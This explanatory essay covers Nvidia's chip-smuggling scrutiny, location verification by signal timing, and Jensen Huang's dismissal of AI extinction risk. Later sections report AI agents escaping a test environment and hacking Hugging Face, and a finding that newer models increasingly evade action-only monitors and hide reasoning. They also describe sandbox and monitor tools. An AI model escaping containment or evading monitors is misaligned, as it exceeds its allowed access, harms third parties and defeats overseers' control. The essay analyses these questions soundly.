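The inquiry reached Jensen Huang because he had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until 2025. Press reports alleged that she had worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies and Reuters could not verify. These reports led to Jensen Huang's resignation. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him only days after Nvidia's chair had said it did not intend to. He returned the same day the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed.

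Huang told the senators that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information and "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which doesn't contradict this, because a company can cut off a customer as a precaution. But it does mean that within weeks of Huang's remarks in Taipei, Nvidia thought at least one large buyer was too risky to supply. What Nvidia knew before then matters more, because US investigators had already been looking at Megaspeed for months.

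Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. These changes should help Nvidia vet its buyers, but they won't let it track chips after the sale.

### Can Nvidia track its chips?

Nvidia used to say that it couldn't track its products once it had sold them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who helped to write the Chip Security Act, has said that the company privately told him tracking was feasible. The basic method is simple. A server in a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

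greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China. In practice the limit is tighter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

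A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can't appear closer to the server than it is. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since another machine near the server could then answer in its place. But the method would have caught the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, because they had no chips to sign the reply.

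In August 2025 Nvidia argued in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that building such controls into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a serious argument against a kill switch. Remote shutdown requires a way for an outsider to send a command that stops the chip, and a hacker who found it could turn off hospitals' and banks' computers along with everyone else's. The risk is much smaller with a location check, which only requires the chip to respond to a query. A hacker who broke into that system would learn roughly where some chips are.

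The post was therefore a good argument against remote shutdown but a poor one against the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to blur the difference, because China's internet regulator had just summoned it over alleged back doors in the H20. The company's worry still has some basis, because a later law could require chips to stop working if they failed a location check.

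Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking considerably. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software that could help to show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Nvidia can no longer argue that tracking is impractical if it requires customers to use tracking software, though it can fairly say that software an operator knowingly installs isn't a secret back door.

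Fleet Intelligence depends on the operator's cooperation, and a smuggler can leave it switched off. Nvidia or the government would then know that a chip was not reporting, but not where it was. The software could still be useful if a missing report led to a prompt inspection and an end to further sales. Location checks would not detect rentals, however, because Megaspeed's chips would all pass if they stayed in Malaysia while engineers in China used them over the internet.

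## Why does Jensen Huang reject warnings of AI catastrophe?

Jensen Huang accepts that AI can do serious damage, but he thinks engineers can find and fix the faults that cause it, much as they do with chips. He regards forecasts of human extinction as speculation that needlessly frightens people. He has held roughly this view since at least 2025 but put it more forcefully in 2026, especially in September, when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

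### From "extremely unlikely" to "0%"

In December 2025 Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely". He argued that developers were using new computing power to make AI more accurate and easier to control, as Ticong reported in *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan* (2025). By July 2026 he was more emphatic, telling Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" shape policy.

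Huang rejects warnings of AI catastrophe even though he considers AI capable. Lockwood's *From Jensen Huang* quotes him telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Huang was using a much lower bar, whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company, and he would count a hit app that soon went out of business.

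In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing a slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on 14 September as investors worried about AI spending, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Huang was on stage that day at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when President Trump phoned him and called the danger a "hoax". Huang agreed, though reports differ on whether he used that word himself. He also praised Coxon's courage and said companies that feel out of control should pace themselves, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (2026).

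CBS News released part of an interview with Huang four days later. He said "there is a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, and called the warnings irresponsible. On 23 September he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that such predictions were "hurtful". Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* that Huang also called the fears a distraction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* that by mid-October Huang was saying AI doomers "ought to stop working on" the technology.

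Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argues that the CBS interview was a reversal. Huang made the pacing remark at the September summit, not in August. The two statements are compatible, because the 0% figure is a forecast about the world in 2030 and the pacing remark is advice to a company that has lost control of its product. Huang also told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

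Huang's advice on pacing fits less well with his attacks on the companies. Amodei and Altman said AI was improving too quickly for them to make it safe. His own rule implies that they should slow down, yet he called them irresponsible for saying so in public.

### Forecasts without data

Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10–20%. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang replied, as Scribner reported in *Enough predictions* (2026).

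Huang has a point. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but we have no record of any civilisation building superintelligent AI. A figure of 10% is therefore one person's judgement, and another expert can look at the same evidence and say 1% or 50%. Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his own amount to a "wild guess".

The same lack of data undermines Huang's own estimate that the risk is zero. A government also doesn't need an exact probability to take precautions, since even a 1% chance of human extinction would justify a lot of spending.

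Huang's forecast also covers only the next few years. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger judges current models to be low-risk, so he would probably put more of the danger in the later years. Huang could easily be right about the years to 2030 even if a catastrophe came later.

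Huang also says that the doomers' "track record is literally horrible". *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* (龙, 2026) reports the failed predictions he listed at the All-In Summit. AI was supposed to replace radiologists within five years, write 90% of code within a year and eliminate half of entry-level jobs even sooner. Some people also thought that GPT-2, a 2019 language model that now looks primitive, was too dangerous to release.

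Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed badly. The forecast about code looks merely premature, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Most of the list concerns jobs, though, and someone who misjudges how quickly hospitals will replace their staff can still be right about whether anyone can control a superintelligent system. A record of past extinction forecasts also can't include a correct one, because nobody would have survived to record it.

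### Fear and self-interest

Huang thinks the warnings do harm. He told Klein that they could discourage young people from going to college, and he told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than the technology. His best example is radiology, where Hinton had advised hospitals to stop training new specialists. Huang says that demand for radiologists has since grown because AI lets each one handle more cases. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting longer for scans.

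That is a good argument against careless forecasts about jobs, but it works less well against warnings of extinction, which have little to do with whether a student should train as a radiologist. Amodei wants companies to slow the development of more capable models, and hospitals and businesses could keep using existing ones meanwhile. There is also little sign that fear has held back adoption so far. Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, although customers order chips so far in advance that a panic in September would hardly have affected that figure yet.

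Huang suspects the motives of the people giving the warnings. He told CBS that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but admitted that he didn't know what the reasons were (Hong, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, 2026). In July he had suggested to Axios that some companies wanted "regulations to their advantage". Rules requiring expensive safety tests could favor OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford them, over a small competitor that may not be able to.

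By September Huang was accusing the companies of wanting fewer laws. Competitors that agree to slow down could break antitrust law, so they would need an exemption, and he told Klein he had never before heard chief executives ask for one in order to pace themselves. Both suspicions could be right, since a company can want rules that burden its rivals and an exemption for itself. But companies that sincerely want to slow down together would probably also ask for an exemption, to avoid being sued.

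Self-interest also doesn't explain why many of the people who are worried hold that view. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. Even when someone has an obvious motive, that is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Nvidia deserves the same scrutiny. Nearly all its revenue comes from data centres, so a slowdown in AI would hurt it badly, as the fall in its shares on 14 September showed on a small scale. Safety work, by contrast, uses chips. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang told Klein that the computing power used for evaluating AI could grow tenfold. Nvidia could therefore profit from almost any safety measure except building less AI, the one Huang resists most. He has supported one remedy that would cost Nvidia money, however, telling Klein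 that "we have to shut the labs down" if they can't contain their experiments.

### Safety as engineering

Much of the Klein interview concerned an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Huang saw this as an engineering failure, because OpenAI hadn't isolated the agents properly or told them which ways of reaching their objective were off limits.

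Huang regards AI as software with an objective and no will of its own, and he thinks safety is part of making it better. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*, 董 reports his position as "An unsafe technology is not an advanced technology" (translated from Chinese). Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying that its designs work and 20% into the designs themselves. Chipmakers have to do this because they can't repair a faulty circuit after manufacturing it. Huang says most AI laboratories put 80% into making models more capable, and he expects the proportions to reverse.

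If laboratories quickly adopted Huang's figures, the result would be something like the slowdown that Amodei wants. A laboratory that now uses 80 units of computing power for capability work and 20 for evaluation would increase evaluation tenfold to 200 units. Because evaluation would then make up 80% of the total, capability work would get only 50 units, a cut of more than a third. The laboratory would also need two and a half times as many chips. Huang gave no date for the reversal in shares, however, and growing budgets could soon make up for the cut.

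The comparison with chips has a weakness. Nvidia's engineers can check a chip because they know what it should do. If a multiplier returns the wrong product, it is broken. Nobody can write down the correct behaviour for an AI agent in every situation it might meet, so a list of forbidden methods will leave some out. An agent without a will of its own can still be dangerous if it pursues its objective in a way that its makers failed to rule out.

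Testing is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives overseers less to inspect. When researchers told models to escape from simulated test environments, newer models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. This suggests that containment, on which Huang's whole position depends, may become less reliable as models improve. The experiment is far from showing that AI will kill everyone, because the environments were deliberately weak and the models were following instructions.

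Huang's rule for companies is "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product." He applies it even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He describes this as a collection of ordinary techniques, such as letting a model learn from its experience and from data it has generated. He argues that a company can use them internally as long as it tests the result before release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and a check before release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident.

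More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories have argued in a signed letter that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Huang answered that nobody is forcing them to release untested products and that those who do so face civil and perhaps criminal liability. Liability is a deterrent when a company's agent might hack a website, but it works poorly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Huang's comparison of AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced, also fits catastrophes poorly. Engineers could learn from crashes only because each one killed few people.

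Nvidia has put some of Huang's ideas into a product, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which it released on 28 September. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes two parts of the platform. OpenShell runs an agent in an isolated environment and restricts its access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry monitors the agent from separate Nvidia processors and can stop it within milliseconds if it tries to cross a boundary. Putting the monitor on separate hardware is sensible, because an agent that took over the main computer wouldn't automatically control the monitor too.

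An Nvidia executive said the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if OpenAI had used it during testing. That is plausible, because the agents had to leave their test environment to do the damage. The platform would help less with an agent that misused access it had been given, for example by sending a fraudulent message from a user's email account.

Huang also promotes open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to 虎嗅网, he told Klein that businesses need open models so they can adapt them and run them on their own infrastructure. Open weights can also help safety, because independent researchers can study a model without its maker's permission. But a company can't recall an open model, and anyone who has a copy can train away its safeguards. Someone who wants companies to hold back any product they can't control should be especially careful about open releases.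 Open models also help Nvidia's business, because the companies that run them need chips, whereas Google runs Gemini on its own chips.

Huang favours cooperation with China to address the risk that it will misuse AI. He told Dwarkesh Patel in April that the US and China should talk and agree not to use AI for harmful purposes. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi supported talks but called this answer naive because Huang offered no way to verify that China was keeping such a promise.

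### Doubting doom without Huang's confidence

Huang accepts more of the safety agenda than "0%" suggests. He supports outside auditors, wants companies to take whistleblowers seriously and says that society should tolerate "no incidents" in AI cybersecurity. But he rejects the possibility that engineers could do their best and still lose control. In October he described AI as "completely in our control", a claim that is hard to defend because AI agents had recently broken out of a laboratory.

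In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a sceptical position that doesn't depend on this confidence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change slowly enough to limit the speed of its effects. AI does much better on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs, than on open-ended ones, so it may automate a lot of AI research without becoming superintelligent. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so that an accident or attack does less damage.

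This is a stronger case than Huang's because it allows for laboratories making mistakes. Its weak point is that slow adoption doesn't protect people from AI they haven't adopted, such as the agents that hacked Hugging Face.
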